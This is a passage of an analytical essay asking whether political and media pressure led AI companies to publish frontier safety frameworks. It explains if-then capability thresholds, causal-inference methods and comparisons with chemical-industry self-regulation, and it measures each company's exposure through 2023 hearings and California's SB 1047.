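# Differences between AI companies in adopting safety frameworks as evidence about public pressure

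## What the safety frameworks are and what the comparison asks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. "Severe" usually has a narrow meaning in these documents. Anthropic (2023) had in mind devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI later chose almost the same figures. This mostly excludes biased answers, invented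 facts and everyday fraud.

The risks of AI became a political subject within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a US Senate committee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The White House obtained promises from leading companies in July. Anthropic published its safety framework on 19 September, and the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park in November. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework on 18 December (OpenAI, 2023).

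No law required either company to write such a document, but politicians, journalists and campaigners had spent most of the year demanding that AI companies do something about extreme risks. Those demands may well have produced the frameworks, and differences between the companies allow a rough test of this. Some published within months, others took until 2025, and the main Chinese developers are not on METR's list. Some also received intense political attention in the West, while others received very little. If pressure led to the frameworks, the companies under more of it should have published sooner or promised more.

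### An if-then rule, worked through

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay release or further development until it does. X is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company has committed to stronger safeguards.

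OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model crosses if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means beyond the help they could have got from the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a model that only repeats a textbook would not cross the threshold.

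If a model crosses that line, OpenAI must protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model) to a stated standard of security. It must also have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. These might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use, or limiting access to trusted customers. The level above "High" is "Critical", where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could do the whole job without a human. OpenAI has not specified safeguards for that level, and its rule is to halt further development until it has.

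Determining whether a model has crossed a risk threshold is harder than defining the threshold. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, with questions that cover the stages from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The company sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and either decides whether the model has crossed it or calls for slower studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, under the oversight of a committee of the board. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the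 overall risk.

Under these rules, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, a month after Anthropic switched on its own stricter tier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that these two companies and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) concedes that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but says that these results do not establish that the risk is high. Companies therefore still largely judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold.

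If-then commitments require little of a company on the day it makes them. As Carnegie Endowment points out, someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon and someone who expects them never can both accept the same rule, since the second person expects it to require little beyond the testing. A company under pressure therefore had an easy way to respond, but a company under no pressure also had little reason to hold back. The ease of making the promise does not favour one explanation over the other.

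### What counts as adoption

A company adopts a safety framework when it publishes one. Signing a promise to publish does not count. The Seoul commitments, which companies first made to governments in May 2024, are such a promise. By METR's count, twenty companies had joined them, but only twelve had published a framework by the end of 2025.

Adopting a framework doesn't mean that a company follows it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments (public promises that carry no legal penalty) unevenly, and did worst on protecting model weights. This doesn't affect the question of why companies published frameworks, but it would matter a great deal for judging whether pressure had made AI safer.

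Publication is also a coarse measure because the frameworks differ in content. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory output, which are serious but very different from engineered pandemics. The comparison therefore needs a separate measure of completeness, meaning how many of the expected elements a framework contains and how firmly the company commits to them.

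Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July of that year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its model Astra had neared the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Much of that framework dated back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The date of adoption is the date of the first published version, but text from that first year could stay in place for a long time.

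### The companies

The comparison covers six Western developers and a group of Chinese ones. Their businesses differ a good deal, which will matter when considering explanations other than public pressure.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and earns its money from subscriptions and from businesses that build on its models.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and programmers.
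- Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, a company that lives chiefly on advertising, and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also lives on advertising, and for years gave away the weights of its Llama models.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and has close ties to his social network X.
- Amazon sells goods online and rents out computing power; it makes the Nova models and is a large investor in Anthropic.
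- The main Chinese developers include Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), Baidu (search), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund and gives its models away.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists these four Chinese companies among seventeen that signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. Under the definition above, those signatures count as promises, not adoption.

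### The causal question

The question is whether these companies would have published such frameworks without the public pressure and, if so, whether they would have published them at the same time and in the same form. The three answers may differ for the same company. They all concern a world that nobody can observe, in which ChatGPT appears and the models improve, but politicians, the press and campaigners leave the companies alone.

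Pressure may have determined *whether* a company published a framework at all. The informative cases are companies that never publish, but they are hard to identify, because a company without a framework in 2025 may have been slow rather than unwilling. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. If a developer under that law publishes its first framework now, we cannot tell whether it would have done so voluntarily. Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from the little over two years between Anthropic's first policy and when the law took effect.

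Alternatively, pressure may have determined only when companies published a framework, not whether they did. A company that meant to write one eventually might have finished it early because a summit was near. An effect on timing is easy to mistake for an effect on adoption. For example, a comparison made at the end of 2023 would have counted Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies without a framework, though all three later published one.

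The third possibility is that pressure affects *what the text says*, and it could make the commitments firmer or weaker. Governments that ask for thresholds and for conditions on halting development may get them. But a company that publishes mainly to quiet its critics has a strong incentive to choose wording that doesn't bind it. Pressure could therefore increase the number of frameworks while making them less firm on average.

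Two examples show how hard it is to tell from a framework's wording whether pressure shaped it. When Anthropic announced its first policy, it said that the measures for its existing models overlapped significantly with what it had recently promised the White House. That might mean that a government request influenced the policy. But Anthropic also described these measures as its current practice, so it may simply have promised the White House what it was already doing. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework covers. It said that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm and that the problem calls for society-wide remedies. A reader who thinks pressure matters might suspect that OpenAI felt freer to drop the subject by then, and the text alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

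### Public pressure and its neighbours

Public pressure here means demands from politicians, the media, campaigners and the public, including the threat of regulation. Several other causes could have led companies to write the same safety frameworks.

Law already in force is the easiest influence to separate from public pressure, because a company that obeys a statute is responding to the threat of a penalty. Besides the Californian act, there is the European Union's AI Act, whose Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a way to demonstrate compliance. Some companies now keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. China regulated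 its developers much earlier. Since August 2023, as Zhang and colleagues explain, providers of generative AI that can influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The criteria include core socialist values and non-discrimination, and the rules mainly address content and security, not catastrophe.

Commercial demand for a framework can arise without political pressure. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model may want evidence that the supplier tests it. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic compared its policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a sale, which ultimately benefits the customer. But if alarming news coverage leads the bank to ask for a framework, the effect of that request should still be attributed to public pressure.

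A company may also adopt a framework because its own staff believe in it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's policy as something it was "unilaterally adopting", and in 2026 Anthropic recalled wanting a rule that would compel its own teams to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that competitors would copy it, and claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did. Anthropic has an interest in giving this account, since a company looks better if its good deeds were its own idea. The account is stronger evidence only where the company's conduct supports it, for instance where it acted before anyone had asked. Private advice should also be counted separately from public pressure, because a company can ignore it without anyone outside noticing, which is not true of a demand in a Senate hearing. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie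 Endowment paper, gave advice of this kind. He helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt them.

The threat of regulation counts here as pressure rather than law, though there is some case for grouping it with law, since both work through fear of the state. One reason is that a politician's demand gets most of its force from the prospect of a law, and the same hearings, speeches and headlines convey both the demand and the threat, so no measure of a company's exposure could separate them. Another is that a company under threat can still refuse. It may gamble that the bill will fail, or publish a framework in the hope of heading the bill off or shaping it. The Carnegie Endowment openly presents voluntary commitments as a prototype for regulation. The drawback of this grouping is that a company may publish a prototype because it wants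 regulation rather than because it fears it. Anthropic says it hoped its policy would inform AI laws, and it would be a mistake to count that hope as a response to a threat.

A law that has passed but is not yet in force is hard to classify as either pressure or law. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish frameworks, is in that position now. The governor signed it in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, three months before it took effect. A company that published its first framework in those months did so, by definition, under pressure and not under law. But the law was already certain to take effect on a set date, so such a case is poor evidence of how companies respond to politicians who only might legislate.

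## How differences between companies can reveal a cause

### The missing comparison

Whether public pressure caused OpenAI to publish a framework in December 2023 depends on what the company would have done without that pressure. Statisticians write Y(1) for what a company does under pressure and Y(0) for what it does without it, so the effect of pressure is Y(1) − Y(0). Because OpenAI was under pressure, researchers cannot observe its Y(0), the counterfactual, and have to estimate it from something they can observe.

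The company's own past is the nearest substitute, but a weak one. Conner writes in *Shareholders Nudge Companies* that Dow Chemical, Exxon Mobil and several other companies received shareholder resolutions between 2004 and 2006 pressing them to protect the environment better. In 2006 and 2007 the same companies shared data with the Carbon Disclosure Project, a London organisation that collects environmental information from businesses. The resolutions may well have been the reason. But companies that received no resolution may have started sharing data in the same years, and unless we know whether they did, the order of events is only weak evidence that the resolutions caused the change.

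Other companies can therefore show what the first one would have done without the pressure, provided that they resemble it in everything else. An experimenter would make the groups similar by assigning the pressure at random. If a coin toss decided whether each AI company was called to a Senate hearing, the two groups would on average have similar models, staff and customers, and a large enough gap in adoption would be the effect of the hearing. In a natural experiment, circumstances divide the groups instead of a researcher. In the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War, for example, officials drew birth dates to decide whom the army would call up first, so men whose dates were drawn early differed only by luck from those whose dates were drawn late.

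Few natural experiments are that clean. Sekhon and Titiunik point out that researchers usually don't know that chance decided who was affected, but assume that the event struck "as-if at random". In *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* (2012), they examine four published natural experiments and conclude that, even where chance did assign the intervention, the comparison needed further assumptions that were hard to defend. In *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* (2012), a standard textbook, Dunning advises researchers to test how plausible "as-if random" is before reporting any results, because a simple difference between averages may mean little if the groups differed to begin with.

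The comparison of AI companies fails this test because politicians and journalists had reasons for choosing whom to question. OpenAI attracted attention because it had released ChatGPT, and a company with very capable models has more reason to test them for dangerous abilities. Being ahead technically is therefore a confounder, a factor that affects both exposure to public pressure and adoption of a safety framework and can make one look like the cause of the other. Size is another confounder, since a large company is in the news more often and employs more people who can write a policy document.

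A chief executive's concern about extinction may also cause both his company's framework and some of its exposure to public pressure. If he signs a statement about extinction, he is likely to be invited to talk about it, and the concern that led him to sign may also lead his company to write a framework.

Nationality is closer to a random source of differences in exposure to public pressure, since Alibaba did not set up in China to avoid pressure from American senators. But the groups of companies that differ most in exposure also differ most in other ways. A Chinese developer has different laws, customers and investors, so its Y(0), what it would do without the pressure, is a poor guide to OpenAI's.

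### Difference-in-differences

When researchers cannot assign a cause at random, they often compare *changes* in two groups instead of levels. The method is called difference-in-differences, and its formula is

**effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)**

In a hypothetical industry, a scandal leads politicians to put pressure on the ten largest firms but not on ten smaller ones. Before the scandal, four of the large firms and two of the small ones have a published safety policy. Two years later, nine large firms and four small ones have one. Adoption has risen by 50 percentage points among the large firms and 20 among the small ones, so the estimated effect of the pressure is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points, or three firms in ten.

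Both of the simpler calculations would have given 50 points. Comparing large and small firms after the scandal (90% against 40%) doesn't account for the lead that large firms already had, and comparing large firms before and after it (also 40% against 90%) doesn't account for whatever made the small firms change too. The formula removes any fixed difference between the groups and any change common to both.

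The comparison cannot correct for groups that were already adding policies at different rates. The estimate of 30 points is right only if, without the scandal, the large firms would have added policies at the same pace as the small ones. This is called the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe whether it is true, but earlier years offer a check. If each group gained one policy in the two years before the scandal, the assumption looks reasonable. If the large firms went from one policy to four while the small ones added none, the large firms were already gaining 30 points on the small ones every two years, and the scandal may have had no effect.

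For AI safety frameworks this check is impossible. Before September 2023 no company had one, so both "before" terms are zero and the formula shrinks to

**(exposed after − 0) − (less exposed after − 0) = exposed after − less exposed after**

This is the simple difference in adoption that the method was meant to improve on. The row of zeros isn't useful as a trend either, because a company with an unpublished draft and a company that had never considered a framework each score zero until they publish one.

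A second invented case shows how the difference in publication rates can overstate the effect of pressure. Suppose that four out of five exposed companies publish a framework and one out of five less exposed companies does, a gap of 60 percentage points. Suppose also that two of the exposed companies would have published without pressure, because their models were close to dangerous abilities, and that the one less exposed company that published would have done so anyway. Pressure then accounts for 80 − 40 = 40 points of the gap, and the other 20 come from the confounder. If all four exposed companies would have published anyway, pressure accounts for none of the gap, but the record of which companies published is the same in both cases.

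The small number of companies adds to the problem. With six companies, three of them highly exposed, there are twenty possible sets of three that could publish first, so a perfect match between exposure and early adoption would turn up by luck one time in twenty, even without confounders. Publication dates hold more information than a yes or no for each company, but they do not supply the missing trend. To estimate it, a researcher would need a measure from before 2023 that varied between companies, such as the amount of research on dangerous abilities or the number of safety staff, and would have to argue that it reflects how near each company was to writing a framework.

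### Companies that watch one another

Pressure on one AI company could also influence its rivals, because the companies compete for the same staff and customers and read what the others publish. Researchers call this a spillover. The calculation so far has included only the effect of each company's own exposure. If there are spillovers, the less exposed companies no longer show what would have happened without pressure.

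Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, found spillovers of this kind in a study of which companies disclosed their climate strategies. A company was more likely to disclose if shareholders had filed a resolution against it or against another company in its industry. Threats of state regulation aimed at a company's own industry also made disclosure more likely, as did regulation aimed at other industries. A study that treated companies without resolutions as unaffected would have missed part of the effect.

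Comparing exposed companies with less exposed ones can greatly understate the effect of pressure if the less exposed companies copy their rivals. Suppose that 10% of companies would publish a framework without any pressure, that 70% of exposed companies publish one, and that 40% of less exposed companies do too, some of them only to avoid looking careless beside their rivals. The difference between the groups is 30 percentage points, although pressure raised adoption by 60 points among the exposed companies and by 30 among the others. If the less exposed companies had also reached 70%, the difference would be zero, even though pressure had caused 60 of those 70 points. Equal adoption rates are therefore weak evidence against an effect of pressure.

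Spillovers are likely when outsiders blame a whole industry for one firm's failures. The American chemical industry faced this in the 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the industry's polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry. In AI, the threat of regulation also affects the whole industry, because a hearing may concern one company's product, but a law like California's Senate Bill 53 applies to every large developer.

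A company can also react to pressure on its rivals by doing less. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model firms that restrain themselves so that consumers will not find it worthwhile to campaign for a law. When the firms cannot coordinate, each would rather leave the restraint to the others, since all of them benefit if no law is passed. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also counts free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation, because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. In AI, a less exposed company that would otherwise have published a framework might leave that to OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between exposed and less exposed companies would then overstate the effect of pressure.

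Spillover can bias the comparison in either direction. Imitation seems the more likely of the two for safety frameworks, because a framework takes little work to write and a company without one is easy to single out. That is a judgement about incentives, which the adoption counts can't confirm.

### Evidence from dated documents

Because there are so few companies, it makes sense to study each one closely as well as compare them. One way to do this is process tracing, which uses letters, drafts, minutes, interviews and dated announcements to reconstruct the steps by which a suspected cause led to an outcome. This evidence can show who asked for what, who knew about the request, and whether the company changed its plans as a result. Dunning devotes a chapter to the role of such qualitative evidence in natural experiments.

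A document's value as evidence depends on how likely it would be to exist if the explanation were false. A *hoop test* is a condition that an explanation must meet to remain plausible, so failing it nearly rules the explanation out. If pressure caused a framework, for example, the pressure must have begun before the company finished the text. A *smoking gun* is evidence that would hardly exist unless the explanation were true, so finding it nearly proves the explanation. An example is a message in which an executive brings forward publication because a minister has asked for it.

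Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how hoop tests and smoking guns differ. In an example with invented figures, a researcher starts out thinking it 50% likely that pressure caused a framework. Evidence that would exist in 95% of cases if pressure was the cause, and in 60% if it was not, is a hoop test. Finding it raises the probability only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%, but finding that it doesn't exist cuts the probability to 11%. A message that would turn up in 20% of cases if pressure was the cause, and in 2% if it was not, is a smoking gun. Finding it raises the probability to 91%, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 45%, since most executives don't write such things down where outsiders can read them.

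The most obvious hoop test, whether pressure came before a framework, is nearly useless here. Demands on AI companies began months before the first framework appeared, so every framework passes, whatever its cause. A sharper test is whether a particular demand came before a particular commitment that was absent from the company's earlier plans. Drafts would be especially useful, because a threshold that appears in a text just after a government asks for it is hard to explain except as a response to that request.

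Most of the available documents are public announcements, which companies write with an audience in mind. A company may thank a government for its leadership even if it had already planned its framework. Dates are more reliable than stated motives, as are statements that could hurt the company, such as an admission that it delayed a product.

### What each explanation predicts

Besides public pressure, there are three main reasons a company might publish a safety framework. Its models may be among the most capable in existence, so it encounters dangerous abilities before other companies do. It may employ people who care about severe risks and would have written a framework without pressure. Or it may be imitating a company that already has one. These explanations predict different patterns of adoption.

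| Explanation | Order of adoption | Wording | Chinese developers | When pressure falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Most exposed companies first, with clusters around hearings, summits and bills | Contains what governments asked for, often in cautious terms | Few or late frameworks, unless their own government asks | Fewer first frameworks; looser revisions |
| Technical frontier | Companies with the most capable models first, however famous they are | Most detailed on the abilities the next models are close to having | Frameworks appear as their models catch up | Little change; more detail as models improve |
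| Safety-minded staff | Companies with the most worried founders and staff first, possibly before anyone asks | Costly commitments that no government requested | Depends on the people in each laboratory | Little change until those people leave or lose influence |
| Imitation | One pioneer, then its closest rivals after a delay | Structure and phrases borrowed from earlier frameworks | Late frameworks that resemble Western ones, if they see Western laboratories as peers | Continues while the pioneer keeps its framework; weakens if the pioneer retreats |

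It is hard to tell from the order of adoption whether public pressure or frontier capability led companies to publish safety frameworks, because famous companies tend to have capable models. Companies that are very exposed to public pressure but technically behind, or at the frontier but little known, would be more informative. Early publication by the first group would support the pressure explanation, and early publication by the second would support the capability explanation.

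The wording of a safety framework is also hard to interpret as evidence of public pressure. *U.S. corporations climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* hypothesises that heightened attention and uncertainty lead firms to signal involvement in an issue while avoiding commitments to which outsiders could hold them. The study found that firms with experience of both domestic and foreign climate regulation were less likely to draw up plans to cut emissions than firms with experience of only one. If AI companies behave in the same way, a company under heavy pressure could still publish a loosely worded framework. Burdensome commitments that nobody requested are stronger evidence, and they support the explanation that staff drove adoption.

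More public pressure does not necessarily make a company more likely to adopt a safety framework. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, firms restrain themselves when they think this can prevent a law. If consumers find it too hard to organise, firms face no threat of a law and have no reason to act. If consumers organise so easily that a law is coming whatever firms do, firms may stop restraining themselves and wait for it. An AI company that was certain of regulation might similarly delay its framework until it knew the legal requirements. Researchers who expected the most exposed company always to adopt first would wrongly treat this delay as evidence that pressure had no effect.

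The last column of the table is the most promising. A fall in political interest doesn't make models less capable or staff less worried, so if frameworks weaken soon afterwards, pressure becomes a more likely reason for their earlier strength. Difference-in-differences also becomes somewhat useful again, because the frameworks exist by then and a researcher can compare how they changed at more and less exposed companies. A framework that survives a fall in pressure is harder to interpret, because the company may believe in it or may want to avoid the headlines that withdrawing it would make.

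### Unequal pressure in other industries

Researchers have had better evidence in other industries, where they could study hundreds or thousands of firms, often with several years of data from before the pressure began. Their results give some idea of what to expect from AI companies, especially whether firms that adopt a policy under pressure also change what they do.

The disclosure studies are the closest match to safety frameworks because the outcome they measure is also a document. Reid and Toffel found that both shareholders and governments could get companies to produce such documents. Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, followed 265 large American companies from 2010 to 2016. They counted how many of three types of climate risk (regulatory, physical and other) each company disclosed to the Carbon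 Disclosure Project, and how many environmental proposals its shareholders submitted. Companies faced at least one proposal in a third of the 1,110 company-years in the sample. They disclosed more when they faced more proposals, even though most proposals lose the vote.

Flammer and colleagues left out companies that shareholders had never targeted with a social or environmental proposal, because they considered firms without active shareholders a poor comparison for firms with them. A similar doubt applies to using Chinese developers to show what Western ones would have done. The researchers also looked for pressure that did not depend on the company's own behaviour. Activist shareholders often work in "waves", sending the same proposal to every company in their portfolio, so a company may receive one simply because it shares an owner with many others. The result held when they relied on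 these waves. A government request sent to many AI companies at once has some of the same advantage.

Neither study shows that disclosure made the companies cleaner, and a company can describe its exposure to floods and carbon taxes in detail while emitting as much as before. Whether pressure changes a company's practices may depend on where the pressure comes from. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (2015) covers American petroleum companies from 1982 to 2010 and compares activists who testified at congressional hearings with those who protested against particular firms. The hearings led companies to adopt new internal practices, while the protests mostly changed how companies presented themselves to outsiders. On that evidence, a Senate hearing would be more likely than a protest outside the office to affect an AI company's internal practices.

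King and Lenox could directly compare what companies promised with what they did. In October 1989, after the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry had fallen from 30% to about 15% in a decade, the industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. It had ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The programme is fairly similar to AI safety frameworks. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that such codes emerged in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered unsafe.

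King and Lenox matched programme membership at about 1,500 chemical firms with the emissions their factories had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, weighted by toxicity. They measured each firm's visibility by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. In 1990, well-known firms, large firms and firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. This fits the idea that exposed companies adopt first, but the pattern partly reflects who already belonged to the trade association, which had existed since 1872 and required every member to join the programme. Among firms that joined between 1991 and 1996, size and pollution still predicted membership, but the estimate for visibility was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

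The results for conduct were worse. King and Lenox compared members and non-members before and after 1990, which amounts to a difference-in-differences that includes data from before the programme. In one of their models, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2 points (calculated from the published coefficients, 0.108 − 0.091). King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, because the gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis of the years after 1990. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

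One explanation is that membership was a "smoke screen" that made poor performers look like everyone else. King and Lenox also raise the possibility that the programme turned critics' attention to non-members, which then cleaned up under pressure that members had escaped. Under either explanation, adopting the programme did not go with better conduct. Public pressure may still have improved the industry, whose toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the main reasons for the fall were public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

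Maxwell and colleagues measured pollution rather than promises. They compared releases of seventeen toxic chemicals across American states between 1987 and 1992, using the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per head to indicate how likely regulation was. Firms in states with more members per head released less per dollar of goods shipped. Environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states, which would produce the same pattern without any effect on firms, so the researchers predicted membership from factors such as education and voting, and used those predictions instead of the actual figures. This helps only if education and voting don't reduce pollution in other ways, which is doubtful. Still, the study is evidence that a threat of regulation can change firms' conduct as well as their written commitments.

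The two chemical studies can be reconciled because Maxwell and colleagues examined a threat, while King and Lenox examined a voluntary programme with no penalties. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes use the power of campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. This suggests that pressure might lead an AI company to publish a framework quickly, but would have to continue after publication to affect how the company behaves.

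Both studies also depended on emissions data that factories were legally required to report. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI was such an industry in 2023, because outsiders could read a company's published framework but had no comparable public record of what the company did with it.

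## How much political and media pressure each company faced

To test whether pressure led companies to publish safety frameworks, we need a measure of each company's exposure that doesn't depend on what it later published. Pressure can come from legislators who summon a company's executives or write to them, from meetings with heads of government, and from critical news coverage. It affects a company more if the company depends on a consumer brand, or on Western customers, staff and regulators. Different companies are often the most exposed on each of these measures, and a single combined score would hide that.

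### Meetings, hearings and letters in 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and other American officials met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023). The invitation stated President Biden's expectation that such companies "must make sure their products are safe before making them available to the public", according to Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023).

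The White House did not invite Meta to the May 2023 meeting. An official said the meeting was for companies leading the field, especially in consumer products, and Fortune (2023) treated the exclusion as a snub to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Companies may therefore want such invitations, which bring influence as well as scrutiny, and counting meetings does not separate the two. Anthropic had no consumer chatbot at the time, so it was presumably invited because of its technical standing or its contacts.

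Twelve days later Altman testified before the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. He agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The hearing put OpenAI at the centre of the political debate but was not especially hostile.

The same subcommittee was much harder on Meta. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days somebody put the full model on a file-sharing network. On 6 June the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, sent Zuckerberg nine questions and gave him nine days to answer. They wrote that Meta appeared to have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release, and compared its sparse documentation unfavourably with OpenAI's (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023).

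Most of the harms in the letter were everyday ones such as spam, fraud, malware and harassment. But in their sixth question, the senators asked whether Meta had a policy on when to withhold a model from the public, for example because it was highly capable at particular tasks. This was close to asking for a capability threshold, and it came three months before any company had published a safety framework. The senators also asked whether Meta could publish its method for evaluating risks before a release. Few other public requests in 2023 came as close to asking a single company for a framework.

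Amodei testified before the subcommittee on 25 July. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May.

In the autumn Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, held nine private "Insight Forums" on AI. More than 65 senators attended the first, on 13 September, where 22 guests spoke and senators could not ask questions. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk among the guests, and *Musk, Zuckerberg among tech titans converging for Senate AI forum* (Roll Call, 2023) also lists Pichai and Nadella among those expected. Hawley called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). He was complaining that the companies had too much access, not that they were under too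 much pressure. Nobody at the first forum proposed voluntary commitments.

Miller names the guests at the eight later forums. Those lists show two seats for Google, one each for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and none for Amazon or xAI. The subjects of the forums matter more than the totals. Google's seats were at sessions on elections and on "high impact" uses such as finance and health care, and Meta's was at the session on elections. Of the six companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a seat at the eighth forum, on 6 December, which covered "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened it by asking all seventeen participants how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

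OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness, to that forum, which it could do only because it already had a team working on severe risks. It published its trial framework twelve days later, and Anthropic had published its own in September. Some political attention may therefore have resulted from a company's safety work, so the later political events are weaker evidence of exposure to pressure than those of May and June.

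### 2024 and the fight over SB 1047

OpenAI continued to attract political attention in 2024. In July, five senators wrote to Altman to ask how the company was keeping its safety promises, after employees had accused it of rushing its safety tests and discouraging criticism. But the largest source of pressure that year was a bill in California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters or large offices.

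California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final version would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation led to serious harm. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Companies therefore faced a real prospect for more than half a year that the law would require something very like a safety framework.

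The bill created little difference in exposure between companies, because it applied to any sufficiently large developer that did business in the state. But it would have affected Meta more than most, since a company that releases a model's weights can't recall them or monitor how people use them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk endorsed the bill. Amazon took little visible part in the debate.

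Opposition to a bill is a poor measure of pressure, since a company may oppose it because it expects heavy costs, would prefer a federal law, or dislikes regulation in general. Still, SB 1047 probably put less pressure on Anthropic than on Meta. A bill threatens only a company that would rather avoid it, and Anthropic had already published a framework when Wiener introduced this one. SB 1047 is therefore more useful for studying when the remaining companies acted than for ranking all six by the pressure they faced.

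### Counting media mentions

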